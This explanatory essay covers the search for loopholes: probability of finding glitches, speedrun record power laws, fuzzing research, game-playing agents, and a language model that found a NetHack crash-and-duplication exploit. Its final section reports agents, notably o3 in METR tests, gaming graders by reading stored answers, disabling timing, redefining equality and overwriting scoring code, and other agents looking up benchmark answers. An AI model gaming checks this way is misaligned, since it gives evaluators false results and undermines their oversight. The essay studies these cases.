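When players record a glitch that has no use yet, they save a partial result that others can build on. Simple arithmetic shows how valuable that can be, and helps explain why players tend to find a glitch late if it needs several unusual conditions and gives no sign of progress along the way.

Suppose every attempt has the same probability $p$ of triggering a loophole. The first success takes $1/p$ attempts on average, so a one-in-100 chance takes 100, but the actual number varies widely with luck. The chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a one-in-100 chance, that is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300.

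Now suppose the loophole needs $k$ independent conditions, and each attempt has probability $q$ of meeting any one of them. If nothing visible happens until all $k$ are in place, the player has to meet them all in the same attempt. The probability of that is $q^k$, so blind search takes about $q^{-k}$ attempts. But if each condition gives a signal when the player meets it, and the player can keep that progress, the player can look for one condition at a time. This takes about $k/q$ attempts. With $q = 1/100$ and $k = 3$, the two figures are

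$$q^{-k} = 100^3 = 1{,}000{,}000 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{k}{q} = 3 \times 100 = 300.$$

A fourth condition would raise the first figure to 100 million and the second to only 400.

Most real glitches probably fall in between. If only the first of the three conditions gives a signal, the player needs about 100 attempts to meet it and another 10,000 to meet the other two together. The longest stretch without a signal takes up nearly all the attempts. This is why the number of steps in a glitch, such as the 30 or so in the *San Andreas* script jump, is a poor measure of how hard it was to find.

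### What does the arithmetic assume?

The formula treats the conditions as independent, but some tend to occur together, like the steps that lead to MissingNo. in *Pokémon*. Multiplying their separate probabilities would make that glitch look much rarer than it is. Other conditions conflict, so finding a glitch that needs them takes more search than the formula predicts. If the conditions can't occur together, $p$ is zero and search will never find the glitch.

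The formula also assumes that the player learns only from the signals. Someone who understands the code can skip much of the search. Suppose a program crashes only when four bytes of its input have particular values. Each byte has 256 possible values, so random guessing takes about $256^4$ attempts, or 4.3 billion. A tester who could see when each byte was right would need about 1,024 attempts, and one who could read the required values in the code would need only one.

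Software testers have tools for each of these situations. "Black-box" fuzzers try random inputs without looking inside the program. Böhme and Cadar (2020) explain in *Fuzzing* that "gray-box" fuzzers also track which parts of the code each input reaches, which lets them get gradually deeper into the program. "White-box" fuzzers use symbolic execution to work out from the code which inputs they need.

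Finally, a signal helps only if someone recognizes it, as Simplistic6502 did with the crash in *The Lost Levels*, and if it leads the search in the right direction. Run time is misleading when a useful glitch loses time at first.

### How quickly do speedrun records shrink?

Speedrun records show how the gains from a long search diminish in practice. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, collected 1,731 world records from 25 categories of popular games, each with at least 50 records. If $R_t$ is the $t$th record in a category, they measure the improvement from that record to the next as $g_t = \log(R_t/R_{t+1})$. Their equation is then

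$$\log g_t = \alpha + \beta \log t + \varepsilon_t.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the first improvement, $\beta$ sets how quickly later ones shrink, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random variation. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between categories. Without the random part, the equation becomes

$$g_t = e^{\alpha}\, t^{\beta},$$

which is a power law: each doubling of $t$ multiplies the improvement by the same factor.

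Erdil and Sevilla first fitted the equation to the first ten records in each category, which gave average coefficients of −2.029 and −1.297. They also fitted it to the first 50 records, which gave −2.484 and −0.934. The typical improvements these coefficients imply are:

| Improvement | Fit to first 10 records | Fit to first 50 records |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12% | 8% |
| 10th | 0.7% | 1% |
| 50th | 0.08% | 0.2% |

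For a one-hour record, the figures in the middle column would be about 7 minutes, 24 seconds and 3 seconds. The 0.08% is extrapolated well beyond the ten records it is based on, and the second fit suggests it is too low.

Individual improvements vary widely around these values. Where the equation gives 1%, anything from about 0.14% to 7.4% would be unsurprising. Erdil and Sevilla used the first fit to predict 1,481 later improvements, and its average error was 0.59 percentage points, compared with 0.77 for a forecast that the record would never change. None of the methods they tried predicted the few very large improvements well.

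Only a few of the 25 series also contain what Erdil and Sevilla call "trend breaks", in which a record that had been improving slowly suddenly starts to fall faster. None seems to have two. The researchers had too few breaks to model, and they did not investigate the causes.

A major new glitch, such as Barrier Skip in *The Wind Waker*, is an obvious candidate for the cause of a sudden jump. But communities often create a separate category when a glitch changes a game that much. The data may then show a new series instead of a jump in the old one, so they could understate how often discoveries cause jumps.

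The equation doesn't directly measure how much search a discovery takes, because $t$ counts records, not attempts. Erdil and Sevilla considered what would happen if runners made attempts at a constant rate and their times were random draws from a fixed distribution. If one attempt in ten would beat the current record, the next record would take about ten attempts. That record would typically be in the best 5% of attempts, so the one after it would take about 20. In the long run, the wait would grow by a factor of about 2.7 with each record, and 50 records would take something like $e^{50}$ attempts, or $5 \times 10^{21}$.

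Real waits between records stay roughly constant or grow slowly, so blind sampling at a steady rate can't explain the records. Runners improve with practice and copy each other's methods, and a game can also attract more runners. The economist Charles Jones suggested that technological progress could also come from combining existing ideas, which sounds a lot like routing. $N$ ideas have $2^N$ possible combinations, so the number of things to try grows very quickly. But Erdil and Sevilla object that a model can fit almost any series of records if its author is free to choose how fast the number of attempts grows.

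### Two frames from the limit

The equation also doesn't distinguish between records set with a new glitch or route and records set by playing the existing route better. Late in a game's history, nearly all the progress may come from better play.

The Any% record for *Super Mario Bros.* is an extreme case. On 2 June 2026, LeKukie set a time of 4:54.365, six frames slower than the best tool-assisted run (Walker, 2026, *Super Mario Bros. Speedrunners Are 0.1 Seconds Away From Perfection*). Niftski cut the gap to four frames on 14 August with a time of 4:54.332 (TechSpot, 2026, *We're just four frames away from the perfect Super Mario Bros. speedrun*).

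On 31 October Niftski reached 4:54.299, two frames from the tool-assisted time, according to Velasco's *Super Mario Speedrunner In Full Cosplay Comes 2 Frames Shy* (2026). Supporters had donated $1,000 for him to impersonate Mario throughout that stream, and he thought this had kept him from getting nervous, according to GamesRadar+'s *Super Mario Bros speedrunner accidentally sets a world record he's been chasing*.

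Each of Niftski's two records improved on the previous record by about 0.01%. Walker credits the recent progress to extraordinary precision and new ways of handling the controller. Players had largely finished searching for the route's glitches, and the remaining difficulty was performing them.

That difficulty follows the same arithmetic as blind search. By August, players had completed the final level perfectly hundreds of times in practice, and LeKukie had played from level 4-2 to the end without losing a frame. The hard part is doing everything perfectly in one run. If a runner played each of the route's eight levels perfectly half the time, a perfect run would take $2^8 = 256$ attempts on average.

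The runner usually knows at once when a level has gone wrong, but can't retry just that level. Knowing this saves time, because the runner can restart the run immediately, but it doesn't reduce the number of attempts. Someone making a tool-assisted run can save after each perfect level and would need only about 16 tries at single levels. Signals of progress are therefore much less useful when the searcher can't save that progress.

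The tool-assisted time is only the best anyone has managed with known techniques. TechSpot says a new strategy could still make a faster run possible, but considers this unlikely. The equation doesn't give a reliable limit either, because the two fits put $\beta$ on opposite sides of −1. If $\beta$ is below −1, the equation implies that times approach a minimum above zero, which would be about 64% of the first record with the coefficients from the first ten records. If $\beta$ is −1 or higher, it implies that times approach zero, which no real game allows.

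Erdil and Sevilla also applied their method to machine-learning benchmarks, using results up to November 2021. Improvements shrank more slowly there, with an average $\beta$ of about −0.57. The benchmark results did not separate real ability from loopholes.

### How can searchers estimate what they have missed?

A list of records can't show how many glitches remain undiscovered. Software testers have the same problem with bugs, and ecologists have it with species. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) connects software testing to ecology by treating each kind of program behaviour as a species and each test input as an animal caught in a survey.

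The Good-Turing estimate gives the probability that the next attempt will reveal a new kind of behaviour. It is

$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts so far and $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. Suppose a glitch hunter makes 1,000 random attempts and sees 12 kinds of strange behaviour once each. The chance that the next attempt will show something new is about 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%, so the next new kind should take about 83 attempts.

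Each kind seen only once would still be unknown without the attempt that revealed it. The share of attempts that revealed these kinds therefore indicates how often one more attempt would reveal something unknown. Kinds seen many times add nothing to the estimate.

Böhme tested this with AFL, a popular gray-box fuzzer, on a program that reads images. The "species" were the paths that inputs took through the code. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 447 paths exactly once. The chance that the next input would reveal a new path was therefore about 7 in a million, and the expected wait for one was roughly a minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had been found exactly once. The chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million, and the expected wait had grown to 15 minutes.

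The time since the last discovery would have suggested the opposite. At 12 hours, AFL had found no new path for 18 minutes, although another was likely very soon. At 24 hours, it had found one 31 seconds earlier, although new paths had become much rarer. A glitch-hunting community could make the same mistake by treating a quiet year as proof that a game has no glitches left, or one lucky find as a sign that many more will soon follow.

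Estimating the total number of undiscovered kinds is harder. A related formula puts it at about $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, where $f_2$ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. At 24 hours, $f_2$ was 42, which gives about 107 missing paths. By the end of the week, AFL had found roughly 300 more. The estimate was useful for showing that most paths were already known, but it was well below the true number.

One reason for caution is that AFL keeps inputs that reach new code and builds on them, so one discovery can make many others easier. In one case, Böhme forecast that the share of the code AFL had run would rise from 70.5% to 71.7% between the tenth and fifteenth minutes, but it rose to 83.3%. New movement glitches can have a similar effect in a speedrun, as Zombie Hovering did in *The Wind Waker*.

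The estimate also covers only what a particular search could produce. A program that varies controller inputs would never unplug a Game Boy Advance during the last dungeon of *The Wind Waker*, so even a billion attempts would reveal nothing about the trick that depends on unplugging it. Speedrunners would also struggle to calculate the estimate from their records, because discovery logs usually list the first discovery of a glitch and omit most later ones.

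### Why does each new bug cost more than the last?

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) measured how the computing power needed to find bugs grows, using almost 300 programs and more than four years of processor time. They found that each additional vulnerability in a fixed period required exponentially more machines, but that twice as many machines could find the known ones again in half the time. In one set of programs, 512 machines would need less than a minute to find the vulnerabilities that one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes.

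These figures come from rescaling time in smaller experiments, so that one machine running for 512 minutes stands for 512 machines running for one minute. They assume that the machines share everything they find instantly and with no extra computation, so a real search would take more computation.

The explanation is that a few bugs are common and a great many are rare. If bug $i$ has probability $p_i$ per input, the expected number found after $n$ inputs is

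$$S(n) = \sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right].$$

A search probably won't find a bug until $n$ gets close to $1/p_i$, but soon after that it probably will. If the probabilities are 1/10, 1/100, 1/1,000 and so on, ten attempts will probably find the first bug, and each further bug takes about ten times as many attempts as the one before. The law doesn't hold if all the bugs are equally likely or if only one is left.

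Differences in the number of conditions each bug needs would produce this sort of spread. If each condition has a one-in-100 chance of being met, bugs that need one, two or three conditions have probabilities of 1/100, 1/10,000 and 1/1,000,000. This may partly explain why rare bugs are so numerous, although Böhme and Falk did not count the conditions behind each bug.

Both fuzzers in the main experiments used signals from the code, so signals evidently don't prevent the exponential growth in search effort. They do make added effort more productive, provided the searchers share their partial finds. In a preliminary experiment, Böhme and Falk compared 32 blind fuzzers with 32 that used signals. Without sharing, the fuzzers that used signals gained little more from added machines than the blind ones did, but with sharing they covered far more code. Glitch hunters share their partial finds on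 forums and chat servers.

Other research also finds diminishing returns, but estimates of how fast they diminish vary. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment in which code coverage grew roughly with the logarithm of time. That fits Böhme and Falk's law and implies that the discovery rate falls to about a tenth when the search has run ten times as long. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) gives a much steeper decline for one type of blind fuzzing, to between a hundredth and a ten-thousandth.

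Searchers can also save effort by choosing better places to look. *Raise or Check?* (2026) simulated several ways of dividing fuzzing sessions among software projects. The number of sessions needed per vulnerability ranged from about 92 to 180, depending on the strategy.

### What do new searchers add?

Large groups of bug hunters seem to run out of discoveries more slowly than blind fuzzers do. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 schemes on HackerOne, where organizations pay outsiders to report security flaws. The rate of discovery fell in proportion to $t^{-0.4}$, where $t$ is the time since a scheme's launch, so when a scheme was ten times as old, the rate was still about 40% as high.

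Individual researchers ran out of new bugs much faster. The probability that a researcher would find a $k$th bug in the same scheme fell in proportion to $k^{-1.85}$, which makes a tenth bug about 70 times less likely than a first. But the total number of bugs grew with the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so a scheme with twice as many researchers found about 2.1 times as many bugs. Maillart and colleagues conclude that researchers complement each other, because each brings different skills and habits.

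Suppose, for example, that one player in 100 has an unusual habit that triggers a glitch once in every 100 attempts, and nobody else ever triggers it. If one randomly chosen player makes 10,000 attempts, the chance of finding the glitch is about 1%, because the player probably lacks the habit. If 100 players make 100 attempts each, the chance is about 47%. Both searches take 10,000 attempts, but the second covers many more ways of playing.

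This fits the history of *The Lost Levels*, where someone outside the speedrunning community found the crash. It also means that attempts by one person, or by many copies of the same program, may be less likely to turn up a loophole than the same number of attempts by people who play in different ways.

The bounty figures are weaker evidence of how hard bugs are to find than they first appear. Software with more bugs may attract more researchers, which would produce the same pattern even if newcomers added nothing special. Companies also update their software, so some of the bugs found late may be new. And researchers often leave for newly launched schemes, where early finds are easier, so their individual discoveries fall partly because they spend their time elsewhere. Maillart and colleagues had no data on the hours each person worked, so they could not separate a lack of bugs from a lack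 of effort.

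## What loopholes have automated players found in games?

Automated players have found loopholes in games, including a bug in an Atari version of *Q\*bert* that no human is known to have found first. But most automated players learn only from a score and can use only the controls their developers give them, so they can't find some kinds of glitch at all. In 2026, a language model that a player had set to look for bugs in *NetHack* found the loophole that most resembles a speedrunner's elaborate glitch.

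### Early cases

In the best-known case, OpenAI trained an agent in 2016 to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* using reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and gradually learns to repeat those that earn more reward. The reward was the game's score. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race, but players earn points by hitting targets that reappear along the course.

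The agent found a lagoon where it could drive in circles and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average the agent still scored 20% more than human players. OpenAI didn't report how much training this took or whether human players already knew about the lagoon. In Ricksand's terms, the trick is an exploit rather than a glitch, because the targets worked as the game's makers intended. Trial and error was also likely to find it, since each target gave points immediately.

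DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, which is a reward for partial progress that makes a task easier to learn. Such rewards can change which behaviour scores best unless they are "potential-based". In a potential-based design, every situation $s$ has a value $\Phi(s)$, such as the boat's distance along the course, and each move earns the change in that value. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the total from the first situation to the last is

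$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The targets in *CoastRunners* gave points on every lap of the lagoon, so a boat could keep scoring by going in circles. If the score had measured progress along the course instead, circling would have earned nothing, because the boat would have lost on the way back whatever it gained on the way out.

The *Q\*bert* bug came from a different method. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks to play Atari games with an evolution strategy, which makes random changes and keeps the ones that work. In each round, their program made 798 copies of a network, added random noise to each copy's 1.7 million parameters and had each copy play one game. It then moved the network towards the 50 highest-scoring copies:

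$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sigma \sum_{i=1}^{50} w_i\,\epsilon_i.$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the network's parameters in round $t$, $\epsilon_i$ is the noise in the copy that ranked $i$th, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the changes. The weights $w_i$ are larger for higher-ranked copies.

In *Q\*bert*, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. One network finished the first level and then hopped about, apparently at random. Instead of starting the second level, the game made the platforms blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million points. The researchers didn't know why. The network couldn't repeat this reliably, and scored poorly in 22 of 30 test games that differed only in a short random delay at the start.

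Each training run used 400 processors for ten hours. The researchers also saved the networks after two hours or a billion frames, whichever came first. At that point, the best of three *Q\*bert* networks averaged 8,000 points, so the discovery of the bug probably came later. By the end, one network averaged about 263,000 points, roughly what it would average if it scored near a million in eight of 30 games and poorly in the rest. The other two averaged about 17,000 and 5,000, despite using the same method and amount of computation.

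The method also limits how much a network can learn from one lucky game. The top copy gets about 8% of the weight in each update, whether it scores a million points or barely beats the second-place copy. The network therefore probably had to trigger the bug in many games before the behaviour became established.

Another *Q\*bert* network lured an enemy into following it off the edge of the pyramid. This cost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, so the network could repeat the move endlessly.

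The BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* reports that no human player was believed to have found these tricks. TechSpot's *AI trained to play old Atari games uncovers puzzling Q\*bert bug* reports that Warren Davis, the original arcade game's designer, said the blinking "certainly doesn't look right" and was unlikely to happen in the arcade version. In a forum thread started by LS650 (2018), another Atari fan wondered whether a human could reproduce it on a real console.

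The same algorithm failed at things that human players learn quickly. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, most of its runs settled on diving to the bottom and shooting left and right until the submarine ran out of oxygen. This strategy scored much better than random play, and the search rarely improved on it. So a loophole that is easy for a machine to find may be hard for a person to find, and vice versa.

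OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment from 2019 gives the clearest figures for how much search successive discoveries took. Two teams of simulated agents played in a space with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned reward for staying out of sight, and seekers earned it for seeing them. Neither team earned anything for using objects. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) reports when each new strategy appeared:

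- After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters.
- After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb into them.
- After 380 million in total, the seekers learned to "surf". By then the hiders were locking the ramps in place, so the seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the shelter.

Surfing is a loophole because agents could push themselves along even while standing on a box. A person playing one game a minute without a break would need more than 700 years to play 380 million games. The trick was new, but no human players had studied this simulation, so none had overlooked it.

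Surfing took a long time to appear partly because it had little use until the hiders began locking the ramps, which they did only because the seekers had learned to climb them. Each strategy created a reason to find the next one. Speedrunners have had similar delays. The horse glitch in *Twilight Princess HD* became useful only after players found a way up the mountain.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2018) collects many shorter stories of this kind from people who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In one, a program competing at a form of tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board won by playing moves so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed. In another, researchers rewarded simulated creatures for speed, and some evolved into tall towers that gained speed by falling over.

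Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind and her colleagues keep a public list of cases in which an AI system met an objective as written but not as intended. Both collections are good evidence that machines find loopholes in many settings, but much weaker evidence of which kinds of loopholes are common, because people report the cases that surprise them.

### Can random inputs find a glitch?

Programs can find some glitches with hardly any search. Cook and colleagues tested whether a program could rediscover the spike jump, a basic speedrunning technique in the platform game *Celeste*. Spikes in the game kill the player only if the player is moving towards them, so a player who jumps up through the spikes from below can land among them and jump off again. Landing also restores the player's ability to dash through the air.

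The researchers used *Celeste Tech Training*, a practice game for *Celeste Classic*, the small 2015 original. Their program started at a test level for the spike jump, played a random sequence of inputs, scored the result and reset the level. To keep the search small, it added inputs only on every fifth frame. It rediscovered the jump "after a short series of runs", but the researchers don't say how many runs it took.

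The console has six buttons, so a player can press $2^6 = 64$ combinations on any frame. Over 50 frames, that allows

$$64^{50} \approx 2\times10^{90}$$

sequences if the program can choose a new combination on every frame, but only $64^{10} \approx 10^{18}$ if it chooses on every fifth frame. Even the smaller number is far too large to search in a short series of runs. A sizeable share of the sequences must therefore work, which means the spike jump doesn't need precise timing.

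The starting point also helped, because the program didn't have to survive long enough to reach the spikes. *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022) tested random play without that advantage. The researchers planted bugs in *Ms. Pac-Man* and in *CartPole*, a simple balancing game, and had each type of agent play 1,000 times. An agent that acted at random rarely found the bugs, partly because it lost so quickly. An agent that had learned to play well found them more often, and one whose reward also pushed it to look for bugs found them most often.

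Skilled speedrunners have a similar advantage over beginners. Skill lets an agent reach more of the game, but a reward for playing well can keep it away from places that might have bugs.

Rediscovering the spike jump is much easier than finding a new glitch, because Cook and colleagues knew the jump existed, chose a place where it would help and could recognize success. If they wanted a program to find another way across the same spikes, they would first have to stop it from using the spike jump. That would be difficult, because banning one sequence of inputs would leave many others that produce the same jump with different timings or useless button presses mixed in.

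To get around this, they suggest either accepting only runs faster than the spike jump or building levels that nobody knows how to beat. The first would reject any new glitch that was slower on its own, even if it saved time later in the game. The second avoids that problem, but a failed search wouldn't show whether the level was impossible or the search was too short.

The researchers also built a program that could step forwards and backwards one frame at a time and look for unfamiliar situations instead of high scores. They ran it on three other games and reported no new glitches, but they intended these runs only as a demonstration.

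### What can't an automated player try?

An automated player can't find a glitch that requires an action unavailable to it. Researchers usually give an agent a fixed list of actions, and they often shorten it to make learning easier. In *Resident Evil 7*, speedrunners open the graphics menu several times during a run to change the frame rate limit. Cook and colleagues knew of no game-playing AI that had been given access to a game's settings.

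The best solvers for *Sokoban*, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, plan the boxes' movements rather than the character's and ignore most of the walking in between. This makes the puzzles easier to solve, but the solvers can't find any glitch that depends on how the character walks.

How often an agent can act also limits which tricks it can find. *Super Mario Bros.* runs at 59.97 frames per second, but agents in a well-known Mario AI competition chose an action only 25 times a second, or about once every 2.4 frames. An agent that acts this rarely can't press a button for exactly one frame or choose different inputs for two frames in a row. The *Q\*bert* networks had the same problem because they acted on every fourth frame and repeated that action in between. More training wouldn't help an agent find a trick that needs such inputs, because its probability of performing the trick is zero.

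Researchers have good reasons to accept this limit, since fewer decisions make training faster and, as the *Celeste* figures show, make the search vastly smaller. But the limit also rules out the frame-perfect tricks that many of the best speedruns depend on.

An agent may be playing a copy of a game rather than the original. In the 2010s, researchers held *Pac-Man* competitions on their own version of the game, which didn't contain the original's "kill screen", a bug that ruins a late level. A copy may lack the original's bugs and have others of its own, so searching the copy reveals little about loopholes in the original.

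### How well do language models speedrun?

*SpeedrunBench* (2026) removes the timing limit. Fujinuma and colleagues tested language models on nine games, including *Super Mario Bros.*, *Pokémon* and several open-source games. In one setting, the model sees the screen and chooses its next actions as it plays. In the others, it writes a complete list of inputs for every frame, much as people do when they make a tool-assisted run. After the game plays the list, the model receives feedback on whether it reached the goal and how many frames it took, or how far it got if it failed. It then edits the list and tries again, usually for 200 turns.

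Some models had to find a route from scratch, while others started with a slow example. The results for the first level of *SuperTux*, an open-source game similar to Mario, show how much this mattered. The example for that level took 9,498 frames. Models in the last column also started from the example but could test up to 200 versions per turn instead of one.

| Model | From scratch | From the example | From the example, with more tests |
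|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,918 | 9,428 | 1,847 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1,951 | 9,094 | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,980 | 9,123 | 2,009 |
| GLM 5.3 | 2,087 | 8,412 | |
| Kimi K3 | 2,432 | 9,280 | 1,930 |
| GLM 5.2 | Never finished | 8,887 | 2,228 |

With one test per turn, even the best run that started from the example took more than three times as long as the slowest run from scratch. Part of the reason may be that changing an early input can stop later ones from working. If a model removes a jump early in the level, for example, the character reaches every later obstacle at a different time. Small edits are safer, but they keep the example's slow route.

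More tests allowed the models to escape. DeepSeek-V4-Pro finished in 1,847 frames, about two seconds slower than the human record and within 7% of it. On the first level of *Super Mario Land*, GLM 5.2 came within 3% of the record after testing about 220,000 versions over roughly 114 hours. With only one test per turn, it had taken more than twice as long to finish the level.

These gains don't necessarily involve loopholes. In an earlier version of the paper, Fujinuma and colleagues note that one of the *SuperTux* runs with extra tests improved by cutting deaths from 13 to 2. Avoiding mistakes is ordinary good play, and it can improve a slow example a lot.

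The models did much worse on long games. Playing *Pokémon Blue* from the screen, Claude Opus 5 took 160,021 frames to reach the first badge, GPT-5.6-sol took 283,474 and Grok 4.6 took 477,140. The human record is about 40,435 frames, roughly a quarter of Opus 5's time. It comes from a glitchless category, so glitches don't explain the gap. When models edited Opus 5's run, none improved it by more than 1%.

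The researchers also gave GPT-5.6-sol a much better starting point, a tool-assisted run of the full *Super Mario Bros.* that took 18,834 frames. After 200 turns, the model had cut three frames, or a twentieth of a second. This was not a record, because faster runs had replaced the original, which was from 2003. In a separate test, merging two near-optimal runs produced a run 26 frames shorter than the faster of the two. That is closer to routing, since it combines the best parts of existing solutions.

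Fujinuma and colleagues don't report that any agent found a new glitch. The human record in *Mario Kart 64* relies on a known glitch to skip most of the track, but every model drove without shortcuts. No model finished the race without starting from an example, which may have made the models less likely to try a different route.

The feedback may also have made glitches harder to find. Models that wrote lists of inputs could choose an action for every frame, so frame-perfect tricks were possible in principle. But they didn't see the screen and learned little more than their time or their progress, so an accident that hinted at a glitch would have looked like any other failed attempt. The test therefore measures how well models improve a route but only weakly tests whether they can find new glitches.

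Even if a model did use a glitch in a famous game, it might have read about it during training. Fujinuma and colleagues included less popular games partly for this reason. They compared *Pokémon* with *Tuxemon*, a similar open-source game, and found that a model's rank on one didn't predict its rank on the other. On *Tuxemon*, GLM 5.3 improved the example by 6.9% and Grok 4.6 by 5.9%, but four of the ten models never produced a run that reached the goal. A new glitch in an obscure game would be better evidence of discovery than a familiar one in *Super Mario Bros.*

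### A *NetHack* bug that turned into a glitch

A language model can look for glitches by reading a game's code instead of playing the game. In 2026 a security researcher who writes as rez0 had GPT-5.6 look for bugs in *NetHack*, a text-based dungeon game (*Using Genius AI Models for Important Things*). The model ran under Daybreak Blue, one of two access tiers for approved security defenders described in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

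Within a few hours, the model found a way to crash *NetHack* 5 at any moment. The fault was in the code that responds when a player changes the size of the text window. As with the parallel universes in *Super Mario 64*, values above 32,767 wrapped around and became negative. A width of 65,529 columns became

$$65{,}529 - 65{,}536 = -7.$$

The game then reserved too little memory and wrote past the end of it. Changing the width to 65,529 and back reliably caused a crash.

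Crashing the game wouldn't normally help a player, but it was useful here because of the order in which *NetHack* saves its data. When a character moves to another level, the game saves the old level first and updates its record of the character's belongings afterwards. This allowed players to copy items:

1. The player drops an item and takes the stairs to another level.
2. The game saves the old level, with the item on the floor, and pauses to show a message.
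3. The player crashes the game during the pause, before it updates the character's belongings.
4. When the player recovers the game, it combines the new record of the level with the old record of the belongings. The item is now both on the floor and in the character's bag.

The glitch therefore combines a failure to check an input with an error in the order of events, both common types of fault in the Mario games. rez0 used it to copy valuable items, including wands that grant wishes.

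It isn't clear who worked out the copying method. rez0 describes the steps as something "we" did, but a screenshot caption refers to the model's report of the whole "exploit chain". rez0 then carried out the exploit on a live public server. An expert player called Demo had come close to the bug about a year earlier, when he or she asked whether the window's width and height could reach dangerous parts of the code.

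Other players soon noticed the large number of wishes and alerted the developers, who fixed the bug before rez0 could use the best scoring method. rez0 still had many wishes and scrolls, and used them to create 603 cursed scrolls that summon monsters. Killing the krakens they summoned helped rez0 reach 29,926,212 points, the highest *NetHack* 5.0 score on the server. The developers let the score stand, but they had to fix the bug a second time because there was a way around the first fix.

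rez0 had asked the model to find bugs, so this wasn't reward hacking. It was closer to human glitch hunting with a very capable assistant.

An agent that learned by pressing *NetHack*'s keys would never have found the crash, because none of the game's commands changes the window's width. If the agent could also set the width, it might have found the crash quickly, since half of the widths from 0 to 65,535 wrap around to a negative number, although not all of these would necessarily cause a crash. The difficult part was realizing that the width mattered, which is visible in the code.

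Copying an item would still have been hard to find by trial and error. The agent would have to crash the game during one particular pause and then recover it, and until it recovered the game, the crash would look like a loss. But someone reading the code can see that the game saves two related records at different times and ask what happens if the game stops in between.

The *Q\*bert* network didn't need to understand the game's code to find a bug that nobody had thought to look for. But its creators couldn't explain the bug, and the network triggered it in only eight of 30 test games. The cause of the *NetHack* crash was known, so rez0 could trigger it on demand.

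People have long been able to read *NetHack*'s code. *NetHack 3.6.6, or, How to Glitch NetHack* (2020) describes a flaw in the code for coloured status messages, which the developers fixed five days after its author reported it. The author found the flaw more interesting as a glitch than as a security risk. Demo shows off newly found bugs at a *NetHack* tournament nearly every year. In 2026, the model made this kind of work possible for less skilled people. It took only a few hours of the model's time for rez0, who admits to being much less skilled than Demo at finding deep flaws in code.

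## Which loopholes do language-model agents exploit in their tasks?

rez0's model found the *NetHack* bug because rez0 had asked it to look for bugs. Language-model agents also exploit loopholes when people have only asked them to do a job, such as fixing a program or analysing a log. Most of the documented cases are simple. The agent copies an answer it wasn't supposed to see, submits something that merely looks right to an automatic check, or changes the code that scores it. Agents often do this on their first attempt, though they may have learned the habit in training.

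### How does scoring leave gaps?

To test an agent on a coding task, researchers usually put it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with the instructions and files it needs. The agent can run commands, write code and edit files. When it finishes, a program called a grader scores the result. If the task is to fix a bug, the grader might run tests on the repaired software.

This arrangement can leave several gaps:

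- If the agent can read the tests, it can write a program that gives the right answers only for those cases.
- The correct answer may be within reach, in a stray file or on the internet.
- The grader may check the format of the output but not its content.
- The grader may accept the agent's own report of how fast or accurate its solution is.
- The scoring code may be somewhere the agent can change it.

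NIST, the US standards agency, describes two cases in which models could look up answers to benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on fixing bugs in real software, some agents searched the project's version history and found information about later versions of the code. In the other case, the testing company Scale AI found models looking up benchmark answers online. When it blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosted many of the benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%.

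NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no explicit rule and didn't realize anyone would object. The comparison with speedrunning glitches uses the same standard, the designer's intent.

### What did METR see in 2025?

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes three hacks in which OpenAI's o3 model exploited its access to the scoring code. METR is a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems.

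In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The grader had already calculated the correct answer to compare with the program's output. The program searched the running grader for that answer and returned it instead of doing the calculation. It also disabled the command that made the grader's clock wait for the processor to finish, so the program appeared to take almost no time.

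In another task, o3 redefined the equality test so that every comparison came out true. In the third, a set of programming-contest problems, it replaced the grader's scoring function with one that always reported success. All three hacks were possible because o3's code could access the running grader.

METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 hacked in every run. The model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which may have made loopholes easier to find and prompted it to look for them. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder and used different supporting software, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the scoring code.

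Many attempted exploits failed. In the programming-contest task, agents often wrote code to read the answers from a file, although there were no answers to read. METR still counted this as reward hacking because it looked like a habit the model had picked up in training. It resembles a speedrunner trying an old trick in a new game without having found a loophole there yet.

### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

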